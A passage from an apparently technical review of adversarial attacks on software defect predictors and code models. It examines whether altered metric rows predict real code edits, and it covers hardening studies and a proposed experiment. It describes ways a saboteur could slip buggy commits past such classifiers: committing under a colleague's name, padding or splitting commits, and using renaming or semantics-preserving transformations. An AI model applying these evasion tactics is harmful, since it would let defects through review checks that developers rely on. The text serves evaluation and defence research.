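Awal and colleagues check the prediction for an altered row against the original commit's label. Whether this comparison is fair depends on what the altered row describes.

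If the row is a false description of the original commit, the label is unchanged because the code is unchanged. A different prediction is then an error caused by the false data. If the row describes another commit that the attacker would submit instead, someone has to determine that commit's label. An experiment that assumes the attacker submits a different commit therefore cannot assume that the original label still applies.

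A crude model shows how much size alone could matter. If every added line has an independent 0.1 percent chance of introducing a bug, the probability that a commit of n lines contains at least one is

1 − 0.999ⁿ.

If each line of code independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a bug, the chance of at least one bug would be about 2.5 percent in 25 lines and 99.98 percent in 8,402 lines. Real bugs are not spread so evenly, but defect prediction assumes that metrics such as size have some connection with bugs. A model that changes its prediction from "clean" to "buggy" after such an increase in size may be working as intended.

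The attack success rate (ASR) can therefore count correct predictions as errors. It can also miss errors, when the label changes and the prediction does not. With two classes, the model's actual error rate on the altered rows is

ASR × (1 − a) + (1 − ASR) × b,

where a is the share of changed predictions for which the true label also changed, and b is the share of unchanged predictions for which it did. Suppose 60 of 100 predictions change, and the label changes in 20 of those 60 cases and in 10 of the other 40. The ASR is 60 percent, but the model is wrong about 50 rows. Without code, nobody can measure a or b, so the ASR may be too high or too low.

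The rule against negative values makes this problem worse. With SHAP and LIME, Awal and colleagues raise or lower a metric by one standard deviation. In the sample commit, lowering any of the six metrics by that much gives a negative number, so the rule leaves only increases. The attack can lower the lines-added metric only for commits that add at least 8,377 lines. A saboteur with a buggy commit of ordinary size would probably want it to look smaller, which the attack cannot do. It can make a small clean commit look enormous, but that is the case where "buggy" is most likely to be a reasonable answer.

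The choice of columns has a similar effect. The attack changes the metrics the model relies on most, and if the model has learned anything true about bugs, these are also the metrics that best predict the label. For one neural network on the cross-language clone data, changing the most important columns gave an ASR of 61 percent, compared with 24 percent for randomly chosen other columns and 11 percent for the least important ones. Awal and colleagues take such differences as evidence that explanations help an attacker, but a sound model that responded correctly to new information would produce the same pattern.

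The problem is clearest in clone detection, because the six columns of the BigCloneBench data are themselves similarity scores. If an attack changed all six to a perfect match, the row would describe two fragments with identical type sequences, and "clone" might well be the right answer. Changing only one score can make the row inconsistent. When the Jaccard coefficient J and the Dice coefficient D compare the same two sets, D = 2J/(1 + J), so if an attack raises J from 0.5 to 1 and leaves D at 0.67, no pair of fragments could have those scores.

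Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example from lending. Changing an applicant's status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single column, but the bank would be right to reject the new application.

### Adversarial examples and counterfactual explanations

Lenders and their customers have a use for altered rows that has nothing to do with attacks. A counterfactual explanation describes a small change to the input that would have led to a different decision. Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, points out that the same optimization can produce both. It looks for the row x′ that minimizes

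d(x, x′) + λ d′(f(x′), y_des),

where d measures the distance from the original row x, d′ measures how far the prediction is from the desired one, and λ sets the balance between them.

Freiesleben imagines a woman whose loan application is rejected. A counterfactual explanation might be that the bank would have accepted her if she had earned €5,000 more a year and had one fewer outstanding loan. In an adversarial example, she might claim to have two more pets than she has, which she probably doesn't have to prove. The claim gets her the loan although nothing about her has changed.

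Freiesleben argues that two properties separate adversarial examples from counterfactual explanations. An adversarial example has to be misclassified, which depends on the true label, whereas a counterfactual explanation has to be as close as possible to the original. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, call the two formally equivalent and say they differ in what the changes mean. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for generating the two are equivalent. These results do not remove Freiesleben's distinction, because even when two methods return the same row, someone must still find out whether the new prediction for it is wrong.

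The altered rows of software metrics are hard to classify by his criteria. PyExplainer's changes turned the prediction for the sample commit to "buggy", but no one has shown that this prediction is wrong, so the row is not yet an adversarial example. It is probably not a good counterfactual explanation either, because steps of one standard deviation are unlikely to be the smallest that change the prediction. Awal and colleagues also compare their attack with PermuteAttack, which they describe as a generator of counterfactual examples, and score both by ASR.

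### Gaming and improvement

A person who knows how a classifier works can change their own data to get a better result. *Strategic Classification* (2015) calls this gaming when the methods, "while not dishonest or against the rules", give an unintended advantage, and connects it with Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure becomes less useful once people aim for it. In *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2019), Miller, Milli and Hardt distinguish gaming, which changes features that do not cause the outcome, from improvement, which changes features that do and can therefore change the true label.

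Complexity could be either kind of feature. Take the faulty version of `count_late`, with `>=` in place of `>`, and move its two tests into a helper function:

```python
def is_late(d, limit):
    if d < 0:
        return False
    return d >= limit

def count_late(days, limit):
    late = 0
    for d in days:
        if is_late(d, limit):
            late = late + 1
    return late
```

The helper has a complexity of 2 and the main function 3, so the average falls from 4 to 2.5. The bug is still there, so if the label means "contains a bug now", the label has not changed, and a model that switches to "clean" is wrong.

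Some defect predictors are meant to find code that is likely to cause trouble later, and for that label the answer is less clear. Shorter functions may help the next programmer see the mistake or avoid a new one. In that case complexity is a cause of bugs, and splitting the function is an improvement. But perhaps difficult requirements make code both complex and buggy. Splitting the function would then lower the average complexity without making the requirements any easier or bugs less likely. Records of past projects can show the same correlation between complexity and bugs in both cases. *Causal Strategic Classification* (2023) summarizes the finding of Miller and colleagues that encouraging improvement requires solving a non-trivial causal inference problem.

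Motive complicates the distinction further. Suppose a programmer splits a commit of 400 added lines into ten commits of 40. Many reviewers would welcome this because small commits are easier to read, but a saboteur might do the same to get a bug past the model. Miller, Milli and Hardt acknowledge that calling something gaming often reflects a moral judgment. But whatever the motive, the commit that contains the bug should be labeled buggy, and rating it clean is an error.

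The distinction also matters for defenses. Miller and colleagues warn that a classifier designed to prevent gaming can become too conservative if it treats improvement as gaming. Adversarial training, a common defense against adversarial examples, adds altered rows to the training data with their original labels. For the sample commit, this would teach a defect predictor that 8,402 added lines are as safe as 25. The predictor would perform better against the attack by ignoring information about real commits.

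### Closeness in a table

People don't notice a small perturbation to an image, and the picture still shows the same object, so its true label stays the same. In tables, whether people notice a change doesn't determine whether the true label stays the same. *Feature Importance Guided Attack* notes that, for most tables, only an expert in the field could judge whether a change is imperceptible.

Some finance researchers let attackers change only the columns that experts consider unimportant. Awal and colleagues reject this approach for software because it depends on the domain. Their own criterion is to change as few columns as possible, which they credit to Mathov and colleagues. They don't adopt Mathov and colleagues' other requirement, that the altered values remain consistent.

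The number of changed columns, ℓ₀, says nothing about how far a column moves. The table compares two alterations of the sample commit.

| Row | nd | nf | la | ld | ndev | nuc | Columns changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 4 | 25 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| One column moved far | 1 | 4 | 8,402 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Six columns moved slightly | 2 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 5 | 2 | 6 |

The last row could result from editing one more file. If that file is in another directory, was last changed in a different commit, and was once edited by a developer who never touched the other four files, then adding five lines to it and deleting two changes all six metrics. Because ℓ₀ counts the metrics that change, the distance is six for this edit but only one for adding 8,377 lines.

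Awal and colleagues compared their attack with two others, Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, that changed every column, which they say contradicts imperceptibility. But they also describe HopSkipJump as keeping the altered row within a specified distance of the original. It may have made many small changes where their own attack made one large change, and counting the changed columns does not capture that difference.

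A better measure might be the share of past commits whose value lies between the old and new values. Few commits would add between 25 and 30 lines, but many would add between 25 and 8,402. Unlike a range or a standard deviation, this share would hardly change if the data included a few very large commits.

Even a good distance measure between rows of metrics would poorly predict what people notice, because a reviewer normally reads the changed code, not the metrics. For example, the small code edits that Quiring and colleagues made to disguise a program's author were huge perturbations when measured by ℓ₀.

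### What the attacker can write to

Whether code must correspond to the altered row depends on where the attacker can intervene. An attacker who can only submit commits needs a real commit that produces the row. Write access to the stored metrics, or to the script that computes them, removes that requirement. Altering the row this way is data tampering, and the row then needs to be realisable only if somebody checks it against the repository.

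Research on phishing detectors, which often turn web pages into rows of features, similarly distinguishes changing the features from changing the page. *PhishLang* (2024) argues that altering a detector's features requires internal access to its processing pipeline, which can be difficult and costly. Attackers therefore prefer to change the page itself, ideally in a way that works against many detectors. A company's defect predictor is probably no easier to break into, since the metrics usually pass between programs on the company's own servers.

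Awal and colleagues describe a malicious developer or third party who "intercepts the input to the machine learning model" before committing a buggy change. If that input is the row of metrics, the scenario is tampering, and the buggy label is still correct because the bug is still in the code. But the attacker would not need explanations or small perturbations, and could simply copy the whole row of a commit that the model rates clean. Making the classifier more robust would not help, because any accurate model should rate that row clean. The company could defend itself by restricting access to the metrics, or by recomputing them from the commit and comparing the results.

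Some information falls between these two kinds of access because the extractor accepts it without checking, like the number of pets on the loan form. Git, the most widely used version-control system, records whatever author name a programmer has configured. Unless a project verifies identities another way, a newcomer could inflate the experience metrics by committing under an experienced colleague's name. If the extractor identifies bug fixes by looking for certain words in commit messages, the programmer can also choose whether a commit counts as one. A feature-space attack limited to such metrics would be realistic without any change to the code.

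Awal and colleagues say the effect on source code is outside the scope of their study because they had only the extracted tables. This is a fair limit for an experiment, but a malicious developer would also have the code.

An altered row could also represent an extractor's measurement error rather than an attack. The label stays the same because the code does. A test of this kind would have to use errors that real extractors make, and counting 25 lines as 8,402 is unlikely to be one of them.

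### When edited code fails the same test

Editing the code guarantees a real row of metrics, but the label may still change. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 papers that test models by transforming programs. The usual method is to apply an edit that should preserve the program's behavior and check that the model's prediction stays the same. Equivalence to the original program serves as an "implicit oracle", so the correct answer doesn't have to be found again. This works only if the edit preserves behavior and the label depends on nothing but behavior.

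An edit can preserve the correct label without preserving the program's behavior. Asgari and colleagues mention work on type inference, where the model predicts the type of a value. Replacing the number 5 with 7 changes what a program does, but the correct answer is still "integer". The opposite can happen in clone detection. If the task is to find near-copies, rewriting one fragment thoroughly enough can mean the pair no longer counts as clones, even though both fragments still do the same thing.

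*Towards Making Deep Learning-based Vulnerability Detectors Robust* (2021) checks the two requirements separately. It relies on Tigress, a tool designed to transform programs without changing their behavior, and uses eight non-obfuscating transformations. To check whether the vulnerability remained, the researchers marked each vulnerable line in the original, traced it to the transformed program, and examined the result by hand.

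Published transformations do not always preserve behavior. Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen (2025), in *Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators*, found 28 publications that used 94 different transformations described as semantics-preserving. They selected four publications that had shared code and several transformations for C or C++, among them the authorship attack by Quiring and colleagues. They applied the resulting 39 transformations to functions from Devign, a collection of 27,318 functions from open-source projects, and checked up to 20 results of each transformation by hand. They found that 23 of the 39 had changed the behavior of at least one function.

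One of the faulty transformations moved the declaration of a variable into a loop. A short C fragment shows how this goes wrong:

```c
int i;
for (i = 0; i < n; i++)
    if (a[i] < 0) break;
for (; i < n; i++)
    a[i] = 0;
```

The first loop finds the first negative number, and the second sets everything from there on to zero. If the declaration moves into the first loop, as `for (int i = 0; ...)`, the variable no longer exists in the second. A compiler would normally reject the result. But if the file also has a global variable called `i`, the program compiles, and the second loop starts from whatever value the global variable has.

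A single fault was enough to exclude a transformation, so the exclusion of 23 out of 39 does not mean that most edited functions were broken. Some faults arose because a transformation was applied to code it wasn't designed for. For instance, Devign contains functions with embedded assembly language, which one renaming tool did not handle. Hort and colleagues also worked with single functions, while some of the original tools were designed for whole files. The result therefore shows that a transformation can be safe on one data set and unsafe on another, not that the earlier experiments were wrong. Quiring and colleagues, for example, had checked the output of every altered program. Hort and colleagues also warn that the 16 transformations that passed may have faults they did not find.

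Those 16 still changed the predictions of two vulnerability detectors in 49 percent of cases. Only four of them applied to every function in the test set, and these changed whitespace, comments or dead code. Such edits are easier to get right than moving a declaration, but a reviewer may find them odd. Risse and Böhme tested whether transformations make code less natural in *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection* (2023), one of the four sources that Hort and colleagues used. They measured naturalness by cross-entropy, which is high when a language model predicts the code poorly, and report that their 11 transformations did not make code less natural. This measure cannot detect a changed label, because code with a bug can look natural.

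## Whether results on metrics predict results on code

Awal and colleagues' attack on metric rows had success rates between 11.5 and 86.6 percent. A company that relies on a defect predictor needs to know the share of commits for which a programmer could fool the predictor by editing code. Nobody can calculate that share from the attack's success rates, because they depend on how well the attack searches as well as on the model.

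### What a success rate bounds

Suppose a model correctly flags ten buggy commits, and a set of rules allows every row that a permitted edit could produce. The table's second and third columns show what is possible for each commit, which a researcher normally doesn't know. A, B and C are three attacks on the rows.

| Commits | Permitted row that fools the model | Code edit that fools the model | A | B | C |
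|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Exists | Exists | Success | Success | Success |
| 3, 4, 5 | Exists | Exists | Failure | Success | Failure |
| 6, 7, 8 | Exists | None | Failure | Success | Success |
| 9, 10 | None | None | Failure | Failure | Failure |
| Rate | 80% | 50% | 20% | 80% | 50% |

A programmer could fool the model on five of the ten commits. Attack A searches poorly and underestimates this share, while attack B finds every permitted row and overestimates it. Attack C gives the correct 50 percent but is wrong about six commits, because it succeeds on three that no edit can disguise and fails on three that an edit could. An attack that ignored the rules might succeed on all ten.

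If a tester proves that no permitted row fools the model for commits 9 and 10, then no code edit within those limits does either, by the necessity theorem of Pierazzi and colleagues. The rate for code would then be at most 80 percent. A working edit for each of commits 1 and 2 would show that the rate is at least 20 percent. A failed search for edits would show much less. *Phantomware* (2026) similarly notes that if a malware detector catches every permitted variant of a program, no attack can succeed, but when some variants escape, the number found depends on the search strategy.

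Proofs of this kind are feasible for simple models. For LApredict, a tester can calculate the prediction for every possible number of added lines. If the predicted risk never falls as that number rises, adding comments cannot make a buggy commit look clean. The same reasoning covers models with many inputs if the score never falls when an input rises. *Certifiably robust malware detectors by design* (2025) notes that earlier work used such monotonic models to resist some attacks, but that this made detection significantly worse. A monotonic defect predictor would resist any edit that only raises metrics. However, adding code can lower some metrics, as when a few simple methods added to a class reduce its average complexity.

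Another approach is to give doubtful successes less weight. Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) object in *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models* that many evaluations of tabular models count successes on invalid rows. Their tool, AURORA, gives an altered row full weight up to a threshold distance T from the original. The weight then falls steadily to 0.1 at a distance of 2T and keeps shrinking beyond that. For a table with only numerical columns, T is the sum of the columns' medians, ignoring minus signs.

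The discounted rate is more cautious, but it is not a bound on the rate for code. The discount relies on validity checks for columns that encode categories, whereas nearly all software metrics are counts. An impossible commit, such as one with four files in fifteen directories, would therefore keep its full weight if it was close enough to the original.

### Training on rows, attacking with real files

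The most direct comparisons of the two spaces come from experiments on adversarial training, or hardening. If altered rows are a good substitute for edited objects, a model hardened on altered rows should also resist real edits.

Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, tested this on four classifiers that detect malicious PDF documents. Their main real attack edits documents automatically and checks that they still do harm. Their attack on rows looks for the row x that minimizes

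f(x) + λ‖x − x₀‖²,

where f(x) is the classifier's score for maliciousness, x₀ is the original row, and λ sets the price of moving away from it.

In both kinds of hardening, the researchers attack the current classifier, add the new rows to the training data as malicious examples, and retrain. They repeat this until the attack finds nothing new or they reach a fixed number of rounds. Tong and colleagues used 40 documents for hardening with the real attack and another 100 for testing. The table shows the percentage of test documents on which the real attack failed. The last column concerns a repair described below.

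| Classifier | Input | Not hardened | Hardened on rows | Hardened on real documents | Hardened on rows after repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 6,087 yes-or-no features of structure | 16 | 62 | 96 | 87 |
| Hidost | 961 yes-or-no features of structure | 2 | 70 | 98 | 100 |
| PDFRate-R | 135 numbers, mostly about content | 2 | 100 | 96 | Not applicable |
| PDFRate-B | The same 135, as yes or no | 100 | 100 | Not needed | 100 |

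For the two classifiers that use structure, hardening on rows helped a lot but left about a third of the documents open to attack. For PDFRate-R, it worked at least as well as hardening on real documents. With 100 test documents, the gap between 62 and 96 percent is far too large to be chance, but the gap between 96 and 100 percent could be. Hardening on rows also made PDFRate-R noticeably worse at detecting ordinary malicious documents when it had to keep false alarms rare, while hardening on real documents barely reduced its detection.

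Tong and colleagues were surprised to find that reducing each number to zero or not zero, as PDFRate-B does, made the classifier fully resistant to this attack without any hardening. The choice of feature mapping φ can therefore matter as much as the choice of training examples.

The repair relies on what Tong and colleagues call conserved features, which an attacker cannot change individually without breaking the document's harmful function. An automatic procedure found eight for SL2013, seven for Hidost and four for PDFRate-B. Tong and colleagues then repeated the hardening on rows, but did not let the attack change these features. Robustness rose from 62 to 87 percent for SL2013 and from 70 to 100 percent for Hidost.

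Ordinary statistical methods would not have identified the conserved features. When Tong and colleagues used a standard method to reduce SL2013 to its eight most useful features, only three of the eight were conserved. Some features, such as a missing author name, are associated with malicious documents only because attackers are careless, and a careful attacker can easily change them. In defect prediction, the number of lines added is similarly easy to raise.

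The repair would need some adapting to work on software metrics. Tong and colleagues define conserved features only for yes-or-no values, and suspect that meaningful ones may be harder to find among continuous values. A count seldom has to stay fixed, but it can have a minimum. If a saboteur's bug depends on changes to three files in the same commit, nf must be at least 3.

Hardening on real documents protected against the attack used in training but often not against others. When Tong and colleagues exploited a flaw in PDFRate's feature extraction, the robustness of PDFRate-R hardened on real documents fell to about 30 percent, while the version hardened on rows stayed at 100 percent. Against another attack, which only adds features, most of the classifiers hardened on real documents failed completely, while those with the repair remained fully robust. The evidence from this second attack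 is weaker, because Tong and colleagues judged the added features easy to implement but did not build the documents.

An attack on rows can produce combinations of metric values that a particular editing tool never produces, which may be why the protection carried over to other attacks. If so, unrealistic rows can be useful for training even when they are a poor measure of risk.

### Why the answer differs between domains

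Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) studied the same question in three domains in *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*. The practical reason was speed, since their realistic attacks took between 3.8 and 22,650 times as long per example as the fastest alternative. The table shows each model's accuracy, in percent, under the realistic attack.

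| Data | Realistic attack | Cheap attack | Not hardened | Hardened on cheap examples | Hardened on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Replaces words with synonyms | Changes letters | 5.5 | 9.3 | 17.7 |
| Offensive tweets | Replaces words with synonyms | Changes letters | 11.6 | 19.2 | 43.2 |
| Botnet traffic | Alters rows under rules | PGD | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Malware | Edits program files | PGD | 76.3 | 76.8 | 95.2 |

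Training on unrealistic examples gave partial protection against realistic attacks for text, complete protection for botnet traffic and practically none for malware. But only the malware experiment compares altered rows with edited objects, because both text attacks edit sentences and both botnet attacks alter rows. The realistic botnet attack obeys the rules of network traffic, and Dyrmishi and colleagues state that its rows can always be mapped back to raw traffic. The botnet result shows that training on unconstrained changes to rows can protect a model against constrained ones, but it does not test edits to actual traffic.

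In the malware experiment, hardening the model on rows that obeyed the rules did not help. All the rows from the constrained search MoEvA2 obeyed them, while none of PGD's did. Yet hardening on MoEvA2's rows left accuracy at 75.8 percent, slightly below the original model's. Raising the number of training examples from 1,500 to 6,000 made no visible difference for any of the attacks on rows.

Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences by where the attacks move the features. They measure the direction by the cosine between the changes δ and δ′ that two attacks make to the same object,

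cos(δ, δ′) = δ · δ′ / (‖δ‖ ‖δ′‖),

which is 1 for changes in the same direction and 0 for changes at right angles. The average cosine between cheap and realistic changes was about 0.9 for text, between 0.88 and 0.97 for botnet traffic, and only 0.39 for malware. They also divide the distance an attack moves an object by the distance to the nearest real example of the class it is meant to resemble. In the malware experiment this ratio was 42.26 for the edited files but about 0.02 for the altered rows.

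This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody moved the malware rows further, or in another direction, to see whether hardening improved. The rows may have failed to harden the model simply because they hardly moved. PGD was at a further disadvantage because it needs gradients, which the random forest under test doesn't provide, so the researchers had to generate its examples on a separate neural network.

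The cosine is easy to calculate for `count_late`. The attack on its row aimed to change only complexity, by 1, while the inserted check changed lines, complexity, N and volume by 2, 1, 7 and 28, so

cos = 1 / √(2² + 1² + 7² + 28²) ≈ 0.03.

The cosine is 0.48 when each change is divided by the metric's original value, so that volume doesn't dominate. Adding comments to the sample commit changes only la, as an attack on that one metric does, so the cosine is 1. If Dyrmishi and colleagues are right that direction matters, hardening on altered rows should work better for LApredict than for a classifier that combines complexity with Halstead's metrics.

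Recent studies of malware detection also disagree. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (2026) hardened detectors against PGD and against real program edits. Training on PGD's altered features did not consistently help against the edits, and training on the edits gave no protection against PGD. The first result agrees with Dyrmishi and colleagues' malware experiment, but Tong and colleagues' tests were more favorable to training on altered features.

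*DroidBreaker* (2026) reports that real edits to programs evaded two Android malware detectors every time, as did worst-case attacks on the features, and that the edits changed no more features than those attacks. The sufficiency theorem predicts this agreement when edits can set the relevant features without side effects. *DeepTrust* (2025) describes a competition that scores detectors on altered features and altered programs in separate tracks, so it doesn't assume that the two results will agree or differ.

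### What happens in models that read code

Results on metrics might also carry over to models that read code, if those models respond to the properties the metrics measure. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, 2025) investigates this with 224,533 C and C++ functions, 6,062 of them vulnerable. It compares a classifier trained on 23 metrics, including cyclomatic complexity, loop nesting and the number of local variables, with language models that read the functions themselves.

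The metric-based classifier did about as well as the best language model. The table gives the F1 score in percent and R², which measures how well changes in the metrics explain changes in each language model's predictions.

| Model | Parameters | F1 | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier on 23 metrics | 7 million | 20.3 | Not applicable |
| UniXcoder | 125 million | 20.7 | 0.42 |
| PDBERT | 125 million | 19.5 | 0.38 |
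| LineVul | 125 million | 18.5 | 0.25 |
| CodeGen 2.5 | 6.7 billion | 18.6 | Close to 0 |
| StarCoder 2 | 7.2 billion | 17.1 | Close to 0 |

All of these scores are low, though random guessing would reach only 4.4 percent. The number of local variables alone gave over 90 percent of the F1 score of all 23 metrics. The researchers prompted GPT-4o without training it for the task, and it scored 5.3 percent. GPT-4o is now several generations old, so its result is weak evidence about current general-purpose models.

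Two models can score similarly while using different information, so Weissberg and colleagues ran four further tests. They could reconstruct most of the metrics from the language models' internal values, and adding the metrics to those values improved F1 by less than 0.14 percentage points on average. The models' predictions also correlated with the metrics. In the remaining test, they changed the metrics through real code, so it is the closest published design to a comparison of altered metrics with edited commits.

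They retrieved the commits before and after each function's version in the data set, and applied the corresponding patches. For every resulting pair of versions, they measured the change in the 23 metrics, Δμ, and the change in the language model's prediction, Δy. A linear regression then estimated Δy from Δμ. If Δs is that estimate and Δȳ the average of all the Δy, then

R² = 1 − Σ(Δy − Δs)² / Σ(Δy − Δȳ)².

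The value is 1 if the metric changes account for every shift in the predictions, and 0 if they account for the shifts no better than the average shift does. Weissberg and colleagues chose real commits because nobody can change one metric without changing others, and because artificial edits might produce code unlike anything in the training data.

They conclude that the three smaller language models depend causally on information equivalent to the metrics. The experiment doesn't quite support this, because a real commit changes much more than the metrics. Suppose a developer fixes a vulnerability by adding a check on the length of an input. Complexity rises by one, and a model that understands the check should lower its risk estimate. If many fixes looked like this, R² would be high even for a model that ignored complexity. A stronger test would compare pairs of edits that change the metrics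 equally but differ in whether they remove the vulnerability.

Developers also made these commits for their own reasons, not as attacks, and some of the commits changed the correct label. An R² of 0.42 suggests that an edit that changes the metrics a lot would often shift UniXcoder's prediction too, but it doesn't show how often such an edit would reverse a correct prediction. Changes in these 23 metrics were practically useless for predicting how the two largest models in the table would respond.

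Results on code may also fail to carry over to metric-based models, as one defense illustrates. *Enhancing and Reporting Robustness Boundary of Neural Code Models* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes ENBECOME, which protects a code model without retraining it. ENBECOME makes 100 copies of the submitted code. In each copy, it picks 90 percent of the names at random and inserts, replaces or deletes characters in them, changing every occurrence of a name in the same way. The model classifies every copy, and the majority classification becomes the result.

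On defect detection with CodeBERT, the defense reduced the average success rate of three attacks from 42.43 to 9.74 percent. On clone detection, the average fell from 21.51 to 1.33 percent. The abstract reports a 0.29 percent drop in accuracy on defect detection, but the detailed results show a rise from 61.86 to 62.15 percent. With the defense, each defect prediction takes about 0.7 seconds instead of roughly 0.01.

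Han and colleagues also calculate how many names an attacker could change without affecting the majority vote. For defect detection, this certified radius averages 1.63 names out of about 6.5 per function. The proof assumes that a selected name is completely masked, but the procedure changes only some of its characters. The proof also multiplies two probabilities as if the events were independent. The guarantee is therefore less reliable than the measured success rates.

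None of this would protect a metric-based classifier, because renaming doesn't change the row of metrics it receives, as long as different names stay different. If ENBECOME made 100 copies of `count_late`, the classifier would receive the same row 100 times and the vote would be unanimous. If an attacker had inserted the check on `late`, all 100 copies would have the same altered row, and the result of the vote would be whatever the classifier predicted for that row.

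CODA, one of the three attacks in the experiment, changes the structure of code. ENBECOME reduced its success rate on defect detection from 44.39 to 11.70 percent, but that reduction depends on how CodeBERT responds to the altered names, so it would not carry over to a metric-based model either.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have attacked a metric-based defect predictor with real commits, so the success rates for altered rows of change metrics cannot be compared with rates for edited code. The closest evidence comes from studies of malicious documents and programs.

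Suitable data exist. Keshavarz and Nagappan (2022), in *ApacheJIT*, collected 106,674 commits from 14 Apache projects and labeled 28,239 of them as bug-inducing. A researcher could use them as follows:

1. Train a predictor on the older commits, then select later buggy commits that it flags correctly. For each one, the project must compile and a test must expose the bug. With 400 such commits, a success rate near 50 percent would have a margin of error of about 5 percentage points.
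2. Attack each commit's row, once freely and once under rules such as nd ≤ nf and fixed values for the author's experience.
3. Search for edits to the same commits from a list fixed in advance, such as adding comments, moving code between files or dividing a commit. After each edit, extract the metrics again from the altered repository.
4. Discard any version that doesn't compile, breaks a test that used to pass, or no longer fails the test that exposes the bug. The remaining versions are still buggy, so a "clean" prediction for them is an error.
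5. Compare the outcomes commit by commit, because equal overall rates can conceal opposite results, as attack C showed.

An attack that divides a commit succeeds only if the model classifies the part with the bug as clean. Dividing the commit also changes the history metrics. When the programmer submits the second part, the first already counts towards their experience and may be the most recent change to the same files.

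The most informative commits would be those where the two attacks disagree. If only the edit works, either the search over rows was poor or its rules excluded a possible commit. If only the altered row works, there may be no suitable edit, or the search may have missed it. For LApredict, the researcher could calculate which explanation is correct, and for larger models a longer search would at least reduce the uncertainty. Random edits of the same size would also be a useful comparison. If they reversed as many predictions as the attack did, the model would be unstable and the attacker's search would have added nothing.

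The experiment should also record the size of each successful edit. Ben-Tov and colleagues point out that attacks on features tend to change either many features or a few by large amounts, either of which can make the real object harder to produce. Without a record of size, a three-line edit and an edit of 8,000 comment lines would count equally as successes, although a reviewer would almost certainly notice the second.
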